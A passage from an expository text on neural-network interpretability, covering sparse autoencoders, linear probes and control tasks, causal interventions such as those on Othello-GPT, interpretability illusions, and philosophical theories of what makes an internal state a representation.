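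When all directions were equally common, the best type recovered 99.9 per cent of them. This type allows only a fixed number of latents to be active at once, and the researchers had set that number to the correct value, which nobody knows for a real model. The failure of the other three types still shows that a good reconstruction isn't evidence that the latents match the features.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders on real language models with restricted versions that kept some of their weights random or close to random. The restricted versions scored almost as well for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85). But the directions in one restricted version could still change considerably. They had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with their random starting values, which allows an overlap of 0.6 with a target at right angles to the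 start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Some of that version's latents may therefore have moved a good way towards real features. The results give more reason to doubt the usual scores than to doubt the latents.

By 2026, sparse autoencoders were a useful way to discover possible detectors but a poor way to confirm them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that the evidence shows a sparse set of directions reconstructs the activations, but does not establish that the set is unique. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including latents that are never active, duplicate latents, and results that change with the random starting weights.

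### Features that need more than one direction

Some features don't fit on a single line. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) cites Engels and colleagues' finding that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Seven evenly spaced days are about 51 degrees apart. Along the direction for Monday, Monday scores 1, Sunday and Tuesday both score 0.62, and the other days score below zero. A unit with a bias of −0.7 would respond to Monday alone, so the network has a detector for Monday. But seven separate detectors would leave out the order of the days, which is visible only in the plane as a whole.

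Olah replies that features are linear if they combine by addition and a stronger feature gives a longer vector, so a linear feature need not be one-dimensional. A circle of days can meet both conditions, with each day as one direction in a continuous family. He suggests testing whether a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. If it does, it probably has a continuous representation and not just seven directions that happen to form a ring.

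*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) showed in experiments that compressing one-dimensional features can arrange the months in a circle, so a circle doesn't prove that the underlying feature is circular. But it also found features that may violate Olah's conditions, because positions along a direction encoded coordinates instead of strengths.

Other counterexamples are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues cite a recurrent network (one that reads its input one item at a time) that encoded an item's position in concentric layers. If distance from the centre encodes position, lengthening the vector changes what it represents, which breaks Olah's rule about strength. The strictest form of the strong hypothesis is therefore false. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* still calls the hypothesis a useful simplification and finds that the evidence largely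 supports it in many contexts.

### The case against the strong feature hypothesis

Smith mainly disputes the combined claim that everything a network computes with is a direction and that every direction has a simple meaning people can understand. If both were true, a long enough catalogue of latents would completely describe the network. Smith accepts that many directions have clear meanings, but argues that these cases can't establish the general claim.

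One problem is deciding what counts as a simple feature. "Dog" seems simple, but it is unclear whether "greyhound" is another feature or a variation on it. Smith also imagines a network that encodes three colours and three shapes, using six directions. A large autoencoder might instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, because this lowers the loss. If "red" and "square" have directions at right angles and a strength of 1 each, two separate latents add 2λ to the loss, but a single latent for "red square" reconstructs the same vector and adds only √2 λ, or about 1.41λ. The autoencoder would then have a latent for red squares even though the network encodes only colour and shape.

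Some directions may also have no meaning in terms of the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and the counter makes sense only to someone who knows the program. Barez and colleagues allow for this by defining a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. Under this definition, directions can still carry concepts, but we can no longer expect a readable catalogue of them, and the claim is harder to test.

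Smith's deepest objection, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can behave as if it followed a rule without storing the rule anywhere. A chess program may choose a move by searching thousands of positions, with no internal state that encodes the reason for the choice. So F may play a part in what a network does even if the network has no detector for F. Finding a detector doesn't complete the explanation either, because one still has to ask how the detector works. An Arabic detector might check for the letters of the alphabet or respond to grammar, which are very different ways of recognising the language.

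### Same output, different organisation

Knowing everything a network outputs would not tell you how it is organised inside. Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated this in 2025 with small networks that each draw one picture by taking a pixel's position as input and outputting its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

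The two kinds of network produced almost identical images. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, however, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye, while changes to the trained network tended to distort the skull in ways that matched no natural part of it. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. The network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several unconnected pieces (fractured), and a change to one property also disturbs others that ought to be independent (entangled). They suggest that large models may have the same flaw, which may limit how well they generalise and learn.

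The extension to large models is still a conjecture. A network trained on a single picture has no examples of the mouth moving, so its loss doesn't reward treating the mouth as a separate part. Richer tasks can provide that reward. For example, gradient descent led Hinton's family-tree network to use the same units for English people and their Italian counterparts.

If the hypothesis does hold for a particular network, the statement "the network has a detector for F" could be true but misleading, because the network might have several. One might detect F in some contexts and an unrelated one in others, and disabling the first would leave the second working. Barez and colleagues give a similar warning about language models refusing requests. Researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse, but other, undiscovered structures may also affect refusal.

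## Carrying information about a feature and using it

A feature detector's activation, whether the detector is a single unit or a direction, varies with the feature. This is enough to support the first of the five claims about the edge-detecting unit, that the network carries information about edges. Showing that the network uses this information requires different evidence, because a unit's activation can vary with a feature without affecting the output.

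Carrying information about a feature means being statistically dependent on it. The usual measure is mutual information:

I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s | r)

Here s is the feature and r is the activation. H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature before observing the activation, and H(s | r) is the average uncertainty after. Suppose half the images in a set contain an edge, and the unit is on for 90 per cent of those images and off for 90 per cent of the others. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit (two equally likely possibilities) to 0.47 bits, so the unit carries 0.53 bits about the edge. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) divides mutual information by H(s) to get a measure of sensitivity that runs from 0 to 1.

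This measure is the same however the dependence arises. A unit that was off for edges and on for everything else would carry just as much information about edges as a unit that did the reverse. The measure also does not single out one feature from another that usually accompanies it. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, a brain response to colour carries information about an apple's ripeness if red apples tend to be ripe.

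### What a hidden layer can add

A hidden layer depends on a feature only through the input. If x is the input and h is the layer's vector of activations, we can split the information that x and h together carry about the feature in two ways:

I(s; x, h) = I(s; x) + I(s; h | x) = I(s; h) + I(s; x | h)

The term I(s; h | x) is what the activations add for someone who already has the input. It is zero, because the input determines the activations. The last term, I(s; x | h), can't be negative. Therefore

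I(s; h) ≤ I(s; x)

The data-processing inequality implies that no hidden layer of the digit network holds more information about a feature of an image than the image's 784 pixels do. Training stores information about digits in the weights, but the weights are the same for every image, so they can't supply information that is missing from a particular image.

A layer can change the format of the information it receives. For example, suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, are each black (0) or white (1), and the feature is whether they differ. The pixels determine the feature, but no weighted sum of them does, for the same reason that no linear unit could tell vertical bars from horizontal ones in the four-pixel example. If two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), their activations add up to 1 when the pixels differ and 0 when they match. The hidden layer has no new information, and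 it no longer distinguishes two black pixels from two white ones, but a unit in the next layer can now compute the feature by adding the two activations.

### Information, usefulness, format and use

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four things people may mean when they say that an internal state represents something. The state may carry information. The information may be useful, meaning relevant to the system's goals. It may be in a usable format, one that later parts of the system can process. And the system may use it, so that the state affects what happens later.

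Information can be useful without being usable, and vice versa. The output of the retina contains useful information about which object a person is looking at, but reading it takes many further stages of processing. A rat in a maze may have a brain state from which the texture of the walls is easy to read, although texture has nothing to do with finding the food. If the rat starts looking for a place to climb out, the same information becomes useful. Even information that is both useful and usable could have no effect on what the rat does.

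Whether information is in a usable format also depends on what reads it. As Baker and colleagues point out, an encrypted file holds its original contents only for someone with the key. Researchers often treat information as usable if a weighted sum can extract it, because a unit in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs. This test is only a rough guide, since some later stages can compute more than a weighted sum and others receive too few connections to compute the one needed.

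### Reading features with probes

A probe tests for information and format at once. Researchers freeze the weights of a trained network and run labelled examples through it, such as sentences with the part of speech marked on every word. They record the activations of one layer and train a small classifier to predict the labels from them. Then they score the classifier on new examples. A linear probe uses only weighted sums:

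p(label | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

where softmax turns the sums into probabilities. Some researchers give the probe a hidden layer of its own, which lets it find information in less convenient formats.

A more powerful probe's score is weaker evidence about the network, because the probe can do more of the computation itself. For example, an image's pixels contain enough information to identify nearly every digit, so a probe that was itself a good digit classifier would score highly on the raw image, but this would not show that the image had recognised the digit. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a score comes from the probe. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and keeps it in every sentence. The labels don't follow grammar, so a probe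 can learn them only by memorising words. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

The test used ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the rest of the sentence. The figures are percentages.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
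| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task but could memorise random labels almost as well as it learned grammar. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word itself easier to identify, which helps with both the real task and the random-label task.

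The control task also has faults. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that it doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes read an untrained model. The score therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, contrary to the idea behind the method.

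Researchers still use control tasks, and the better controls are designed around a specific shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success on a task from states at different positions in a model's written reasoning. A probe could score well by detecting only the position, so the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. This kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between states and labels. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

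Even a well-controlled probe can't show that the network needs the feature. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. For one type of network, probes still identified the tense of new sentences from the activations with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent when the network was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50 per cent for guessing.

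Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the network started with random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from about 82 to 61 per cent. This was still above chance, and it was again almost the same whether or not the training data made tense irrelevant.

In an artificial version of the experiment, the correct answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the *c* with accuracy well above chance, although it had no connection with the answer. Networks with fewer hidden units kept less of this irrelevant information and did the main task equally well. The loss doesn't reward a network for discarding irrelevant information, so a network with spare capacity may pass it on.

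### Shape from shading

A hidden unit's response to a feature can mislead in the same way as a probe. Sejnowski and Lehky described the best illustration in 1987, a network that computes curvature from shading. They trained it by backpropagation on 2,000 images of smoothly curved, matt surfaces. The images varied in lighting direction and in the surface's position, orientation and curvature. None contained a sharp boundary, so the only clue to shape was the gradual change from light to dark.

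The network has 122 input units, 27 hidden units and 24 output units. The input units form two overlapping arrays of 61. Much like cells in the retina, the units in one array respond to a bright spot with a darker surround, and those in the other respond to a dark spot with a brighter surround. The output units encode a surface's two principal curvatures, which are the greatest and least curvature at a point and are always measured along perpendicular directions. The output units are arranged in six columns, which represent different orientations, and four rows, which represent the size of each curvature and whether the surface bulges outwards or inwards.

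After about 40,000 presentations, the network's outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values, and it also did well on new images. Most of the hidden units had developed oriented receptive fields like those of simple cells in the visual cortex. Anyone who tested these units with bars of light, as Hubel and Wiesel tested cells, would have had good reason to call them edge or bar detectors.

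The hidden units' projective fields, however, showed three types of unit. Some had outgoing weights that distinguished between the columns of output units but hardly between the rows, so they supplied the direction of greatest curvature. Others distinguished between the rows and helped to determine whether the surface was convex or concave. A few units with circular receptive fields distinguished the larger curvature from the smaller. The same three types appeared in many training runs with different random starting weights, and each time all but about 20 hidden units could be removed without changing the network's performance.

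The units had edge-like receptive fields, but their function had nothing to do with edges. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, therefore warned against deducing a neuron's function from its receptive field alone. The network supports this warning much more strongly than it supports the idea that cells in the visual cortex compute curvature. The light always came from above, both curvatures always had the same sign, and nobody had yet found cortical cells that respond specifically to curvature. As a next step, Lehky and Sejnowski proposed showing shaded surfaces to real cells.

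### Testing use by intervention

Projective fields were easy to interpret in this network because the researchers had decided what each output unit stood for. In a deeper network, a hidden unit usually feeds other hidden units whose meaning is also unknown. Researchers then use interventions, in which they change some activations while the network is running and let the later layers compute with the changed values.

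Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average. To ablate a direction d of length 1, researchers subtract the activation vector h's component along d, which leaves h − (h · d)d. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, replacing h with h + αd, where α sets the strength.

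Ablation can show whether a network uses the information a hidden unit carries, which a probe cannot. Suppose two hidden units respond identically to a vertical edge, but every outgoing weight of the second is zero. A probe can detect the edge equally well from either unit, but only ablating the first changes the output.

The change in the output also has to be the one that the feature would have produced, because damage to almost any active part of a network will change something. For the digit network, one could take an image of a 7, erase the edge that the unit detects, and patch in the unit's activation from the intact image. If the network uses the unit to detect that edge, its output should move back towards 7. Neuroscientists apply a similar standard. Baker and colleagues cite studies in which electrical stimulation of a face-selective brain area made people see something like a face,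 and damage to that area impaired face recognition but spared other visual abilities.

Joshi and colleagues use a language model's refusals to illustrate what probing and intervention can each establish. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable at that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result identifies the mechanism of refusal or shows that the same intervention would work on unfamiliar requests. Joshi and colleagues also cite cases in which a probe was accurate but shifting the activations along its direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

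### The board in Othello-GPT

A well-known study of the board game Othello combines probes and interventions. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next move from a list of the moves so far. The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers with vectors of 512 numbers. Its input did not include the rules, pictures of the board, or information about which tiles are next to each other.

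After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers left out one of the four possible opening moves and every game that began with it.

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had only learned statistical patterns in the lists of moves or also tracked the state of the board. They trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate for each kind of probe across all layers.

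| | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong about half the time, but probes on the untrained network already reduce the error rate to about 25 per cent. Reaching that rate on the trained network is therefore little evidence that training produced the feature. The 1.7 per cent error rate is stronger evidence, because the same kind of probe had a much higher error rate on the untrained network.

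To test use, the researchers edited the activations until the probe reported a board with one disc flipped. They left the probe fixed and adjusted the activation vector by gradient descent:

h′ = h − α ∂L(probe(h), B′)/∂h

where B′ is the desired board, L is the probe's error and α is the step size. A single edit in one layer was unlikely to be enough, because later layers would bring back information about the original board from earlier moves. They therefore repeated the edit in every layer from a chosen one onwards. The network's predictions then shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence of use, because the probe had learned only to read the board and had never been trained on the effects of an edit.

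Linear probes had done poorly because they were trained to predict whether a disc was black or white. When trained to predict "mine" or "yours" instead, they were 99 per cent accurate. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. Its colour therefore depends on whether two things match, as with the two pixels above. A weighted sum can't compute this from "mine" and "whose turn it is", but the probe with a hidden layer could. Nanda and colleagues, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), also showed that adding and subtracting vectors was enough to control the network's moves. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the success of such a simple edit supports the view that the network's representation of the board has a causal role in its predictions.

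Later studies extended the probing results more than the causal ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe could recover the board even from an Othello-GPT with one layer, so the board can be readable without a deep network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game. They reported up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching activations to the board without supervision, and similar board features in all seven. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence that such models learn the board. It makes it less likely that the original result depended on one architecture or on how the probes were trained, but accuracy alone can't show whether a model uses the board.

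Othello is also an unusually favourable case. The rules determine every tile exactly, the researchers knew in advance which feature to look for, and whether a move is legal depends on the whole board. Few features of ordinary language meet any of these conditions.

### When interventions mislead

Ablation can miss a unit that the network uses, because another unit may do the same work. Suppose two units both output 1 when an edge is present, and a later unit computes σ(10h₁ + 10h₂ − 5). When an edge is present, the later unit's activation is nearly 1 with both units intact, 0.993 with either one ablated, and 0.007 with both ablated. Someone who ablated the units one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Othello-GPT shows signs of this problem. Later layers partly corrected the researchers' edits to the board, and Nanda and colleagues found hints that the network has several circuits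 for predicting legal moves towards the end of a game.

An intervention can also create activations that no input would produce. If one unit is on whenever an edge is present and another is on whenever the edge is absent, setting both to zero puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. Its behavior in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. Patching uses activations from real inputs, but replacing only some of them can still produce a combination that no input would produce.

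In the worst case, an intervention gives exactly the expected result in a direction that normally does nothing. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues warned of such an "interpretability illusion" in patching. Three hidden units are enough to produce one. Let the feature have strength x, and let the activations be

h = (x, 0, x), with output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit carries the feature but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third does all the work. Now patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units, using a second input on which the feature has strength x′. The activations become

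((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′, exactly as if the patch had replaced the feature. Yet the third unit, the only one that normally matters, hasn't changed. The patch works by turning a difference in the unused first unit into activity in the normally silent second one. Ablating the same direction would also seem to confirm its importance, since the output would drop to zero. Setting the first two units to zero individually exposes the illusion, because the output stays at x.

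Should we still say that the network uses this direction? Editing the activity along it changes the output, which may be all that matters to someone who wants to steer the network. But in normal operation the activity along this direction doesn't affect the output, so it can't explain why the network gives the answers it does.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

A more ambitious claim is that a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers test this through causal abstraction, which means matching parts of the network's activations to the algorithm's variables and checking that interventions on the two have the same effect. For example, the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". One simple algorithm uses a single variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the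 other name. Setting this variable to its value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver should change the answer to "Kristi".

To make the matching change in a network, researchers apply an invertible function, the alignment map, to a layer's activations. They replace the part of the result assigned to the variable with the corresponding part from the other sentence, apply the inverse function to turn the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of cases in which the network's output then matches the algorithm's. Researchers usually have to train the alignment map, using gradient descent on this same measure.

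*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the alignment map can be any function, a perfect alignment exists between a network and any algorithm for its task, so passing the test is uninformative. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that each layer can lead to every output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order and give correct answers on the task. Roughly, the activations still identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table, with entries for the activations that produce the required answer.

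Experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. Using non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on the two-name task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that had failed to learn it. A model with 410 million weights began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. A linear map gave nearly perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

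The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. In a different task that involved comparing four vectors, one proposed algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent even with non-linear maps, probably because those maps were too small. But the successful maps worked on held-out test examples, so memorising the training examples can't fully explain their success.

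Interventions share the problem that Hewitt and Liang found in probes. Just as a powerful probe may do the classification itself, a powerful alignment map may do the computation that researchers then attribute to the network. This objection applies less to the edits to Othello-GPT, because Li and colleagues trained their probe to predict the board state, whereas an alignment map is trained to make the intervention produce the desired output. The later edits used only vector arithmetic, so the method itself could do even less of the computation.

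Restricting alignment maps to linear functions avoids the trivial result but assumes the network stores the relevant variables along directions. If a network stores a variable in some other way, as the recurrent network with concentric layers did, a linear map may miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. As with sparse autoencoders, comparing trained and untrained networks is a sensible precaution.

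## When an internal state counts as a representation

A successful probe and a successful intervention may not be enough to show that a network represents anything. The firing pin of a gun carries information about whether someone has pulled the trigger, and the gun won't fire without the pin. But causes and effects already explain how the gun works, so we don't need to say that the pin represents the trigger. A hidden unit that carries information about edges and affects the output could likewise be just a link in a causal chain.

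### Ramsey's demand

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey turned this worry into a general demand, known as the job description challenge. Anyone who calls an internal state a representation should be able to say what it does, as a representation, that a mere causal link would not. Its content has to matter to how the system works, or at least to our best explanation of how it works. Ramsey opens the book with the solid spheres of ancient astronomy, which kept the stars in formation as they circled the Earth. Once Copernicus proposed that the Earth turned instead, the spheres were no longer needed, yet he and others went on believing in them.

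Ramsey mainly criticizes the "receptor notion", on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* lists his examples of states that would qualify, which are edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, fly-detecting cells in frogs, and the mechanism by which a Venus flytrap detects its prey. The edge-detecting unit in the digit network would qualify too. Ramsey thinks such states work only as triggers or relays, but he accepts that map-like structures can be genuine representations. He later complained that the representational theory of mind was becoming the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", a remark that Yetman (2025) applies to machine learning in *Representation in large language models*.

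Some philosophers think this is too strict. Akagi keeps the receptor notion but adds that people ascribe such representations only to systems they regard as organisms. The status of the digit network would then depend on how people regard it, which is odd because the question is about what happens inside it. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* defends scientists' liberal use of the word, arguing that nobody yet knows which properties of the brain will help to explain cognition. That is a good reason to use "representation" as a working label, but it doesn't establish when the label is correct.

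A more direct reply is to show what an explanation gains by mentioning representations. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many conditions. A purely neural explanation would differ each time, while one that mentions the squirrel's representations of its goal and surroundings covers every case. Ward (2026) similarly proposes that the content of a state that directs behaviour is explanatory when the same state can contribute to an outcome through different sorts of behaviour.

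By this standard, calling the edge-detecting unit a representation adds little, because a one-line calculation from six pixel values, six weights and a bias predicts its activation exactly. The term is more useful for the board in Othello-GPT, because many different lists of moves lead to the same board, and the state of one tile can affect whether several later moves are legal. The description "the network represents this tile as the opponent's" covers all of those lists.

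### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes conditions that philosophers widely accept and turns them into tests for neural networks. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform its task.
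- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition. Some interpretability researchers have adopted them, including Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Misrepresentation is on the list because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. In an example Harding invented, a language model wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model misidentified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an internal state can represent a word as a verb when it isn't one. For Harding, a state is an incorrect representation if it leads later layers to process the input as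 though the input had a property it lacks. This usually, but not always, makes the output worse. The cause may be a fault in the earlier layers or an unusual kind of input.

Information alone cannot explain how a state can misrepresent something. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, in the strict sense used by the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that there is an edge only if there is one. Mutual information is less strict, since an imperfect edge detector still carries some. But a false alarm only lowers the amount, and the measure gives no basis for calling it a mistake.

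The edge-detecting unit clearly meets the information criterion. Whether it also meets the use criterion depends on its outgoing weights, and the patching test on an image of a 7 could show whether it does.

To test for misrepresentation, suppose the input is noise in which each pixel is black or white with equal probability. The unit's activation exceeds 0.5 whenever its column has at least two more white pixels than the column to the left, which happens for 7 of the 64 possible patterns, or about 11 per cent of the time. These activations are all errors if the unit represents the edge of a pen stroke, but all correct if it represents only "brighter here than on the left". Whether the unit has misrepresented anything therefore depends on what it represents, and the three criteria don't settle that by themselves.

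### Maps of Toronto

Yetman proposes four conditions that together are enough for representation. The state must carry information about a feature, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman argues against adding a misrepresentation criterion.

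Yetman points out that someone who reads an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver who sticks to the highways will do well with a map on which only the highways are right. He concludes that a representation's accuracy or inaccuracy explains nothing without the algorithm that uses it, so a test for representation need not mention misrepresentation. He adds that knowledge is a representational state even though nobody can know something false.

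These examples count against a simple link between accuracy and success. But Harding's criterion requires only that a state *could* misrepresent, and she allows that an error may do no harm. The highway map even supports her case, because it misrepresents most of the city and is still a map. The point about knowledge is also weak. If a person knows that the shop is open, their belief would have been false if the shop had closed early, so it could have misrepresented even though it is true.

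Dropping the criterion also creates a problem. The edge-detecting unit carries information about pen strokes, edges and differences in brightness, and the digit network's behaviour is related to all three, so Yetman's conditions may allow the unit to represent all of them. There would then be no way to tell which activations are mistakes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, published in 2024, likewise calls Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for its own purposes, but it concerns beliefs, which it already requires to be accurate.

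Yetman's other objection, that Harding ties each representation to a task, is stronger. Harding's method can show, for example, that a state represents edges for the purpose of classifying digits. But a map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner gets anywhere in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Similarly, a state that represents something should help to explain the network's behaviour across a range of tasks. The difference hardly matters for the digit network, which has only one task, but it matters a great deal for a language model. There, a result on one task is better treated as evidence for the general claim that the state represents something than as evidence of a separate, task-specific kind of representation.

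### Flies, food or small dark things

Frogs catch flies by flicking out their tongues at small, dark, moving objects. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's retina that respond to such objects. A frog will also snap at a small pellet that someone moves past it. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the detector represents:

| Possible content | Fly | Edible beetle | Pellet |
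|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Correct | Error | Error |
| Food | Correct | Correct | Error |
| Small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Correct | Correct |

We can't choose between the rows by counting how often each kind of object activates the detector. If the detector represented whatever activates it, its content would be "fly or beetle or pellet", and the frog could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

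Dretske explained misrepresentation by appealing to function. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much petrol is in the tank, so it misrepresents the level if it sticks at "full" as the tank empties. In 1988 he proposed that an internal state gets such a function when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. This account suits a trained network better than a frog, whose detector is largely inborn. But if nearly every small, dark, moving thing in a pond is a fly, the state indicates both flies and small, dark, moving things, and the account doesn't determine which of the two it represents.

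Ruth Millikan looked at the mechanisms that consume the signal, which here control snapping and swallowing. Natural selection kept them because they got food into the frog's stomach, and they could do that only when food was there. On her theory the detector represents food, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Karen Neander looked instead at the mechanism that produces the signal, whose job is to respond to small, dark, moving things. On a view like hers, the detector has done its job and the problem is in the frog's environment. As Harding notes, such theories usually don't count this as misrepresentation.

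Shea's theory, which Harding uses to illustrate her criteria, starts from a "task function", a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. If a state's correlation with something explains how the system performs this function, the state represents that thing. Snapping persisted because it caught edible things, which suggests that the detector represents food, or perhaps edible flying things. The detector's correlation with darkness explains how it finds them, but not why snapping at them persisted.

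### What replaces evolution in a trained network

Shea's theory is the easiest of these to apply to a network, because gradient descent is a form of learning and the loss specifies what counts as doing well. But Harding points out that a state formed in one stage of training may have a different function after the next. Developers often train a language model on one objective, such as predicting missing words, and then adjust it for another, such as judging grammar.

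Williams and colleagues ask what makes a state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. The possible answers they list are the state's inputs, its effects on outputs, the training examples and its relations to other states. If a unit in an image classifier detects dogs' snouts but also responds to a brown boot with a black toe, has it misrepresented the boot as a snout?

A first approach, in the spirit of Millikan, uses the loss to determine what the unit represents. The unit's activity raises the scores for breeds of dog, which lowers the loss only if the photograph has a dog label, so its response to the boot is an error. But this reasoning implies that the unit represents "dog", or even "photograph that somebody labelled as a dog", rather than a snout. The same problem arises with the graffiti detectors that helped a vision transformer to recognise freight cars. Their effect on the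 loss depended on freight cars, yet it would be strange to conclude that they represented freight cars and not graffiti.

A more precise answer depends on the training data. If the photographs included boots like this one labelled "boot", activity in the snout unit would have increased the network's error on them, and backpropagation would have adjusted the weights to reduce the unit's response to boots. If the unit still responds to this boot, that response is a failure by the standard used to train it. But if no such boots appeared in training, nothing favoured "snout" over "snout-shaped" as what the unit represents. The four-pixel network has the same problem because it had only two training images.

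The designer's purpose mainly helps settle what the output units represent. The designer wanted one unit to indicate a collie and another a freight car, just as the maker of a fuel gauge wants its needle to indicate petrol. But nobody had a purpose in mind for the snout unit. A designer might also be unhappy to learn that a network recognised freight cars by their graffiti, even if it scored well.

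The description "dog's snout" is therefore best supported when later layers use the unit to recognise dogs and the training data included similar shapes that weren't snouts. If the data had no such shapes, "snout-shaped thing" fits the facts about training just as well, and calling the unit's response to the boot an error reflects what the designer cares about.

The digit network's confident classification of random noise as a 5 is a clearer candidate for misrepresentation, because the output unit for 5 had explicit targets throughout training. The theories still disagree about this case. Harding's account allows an unfamiliar kind of input to produce a misrepresentation, while on a view like Neander's the unit may only have been in an environment unsuited to its function.

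### Content as an interpretation

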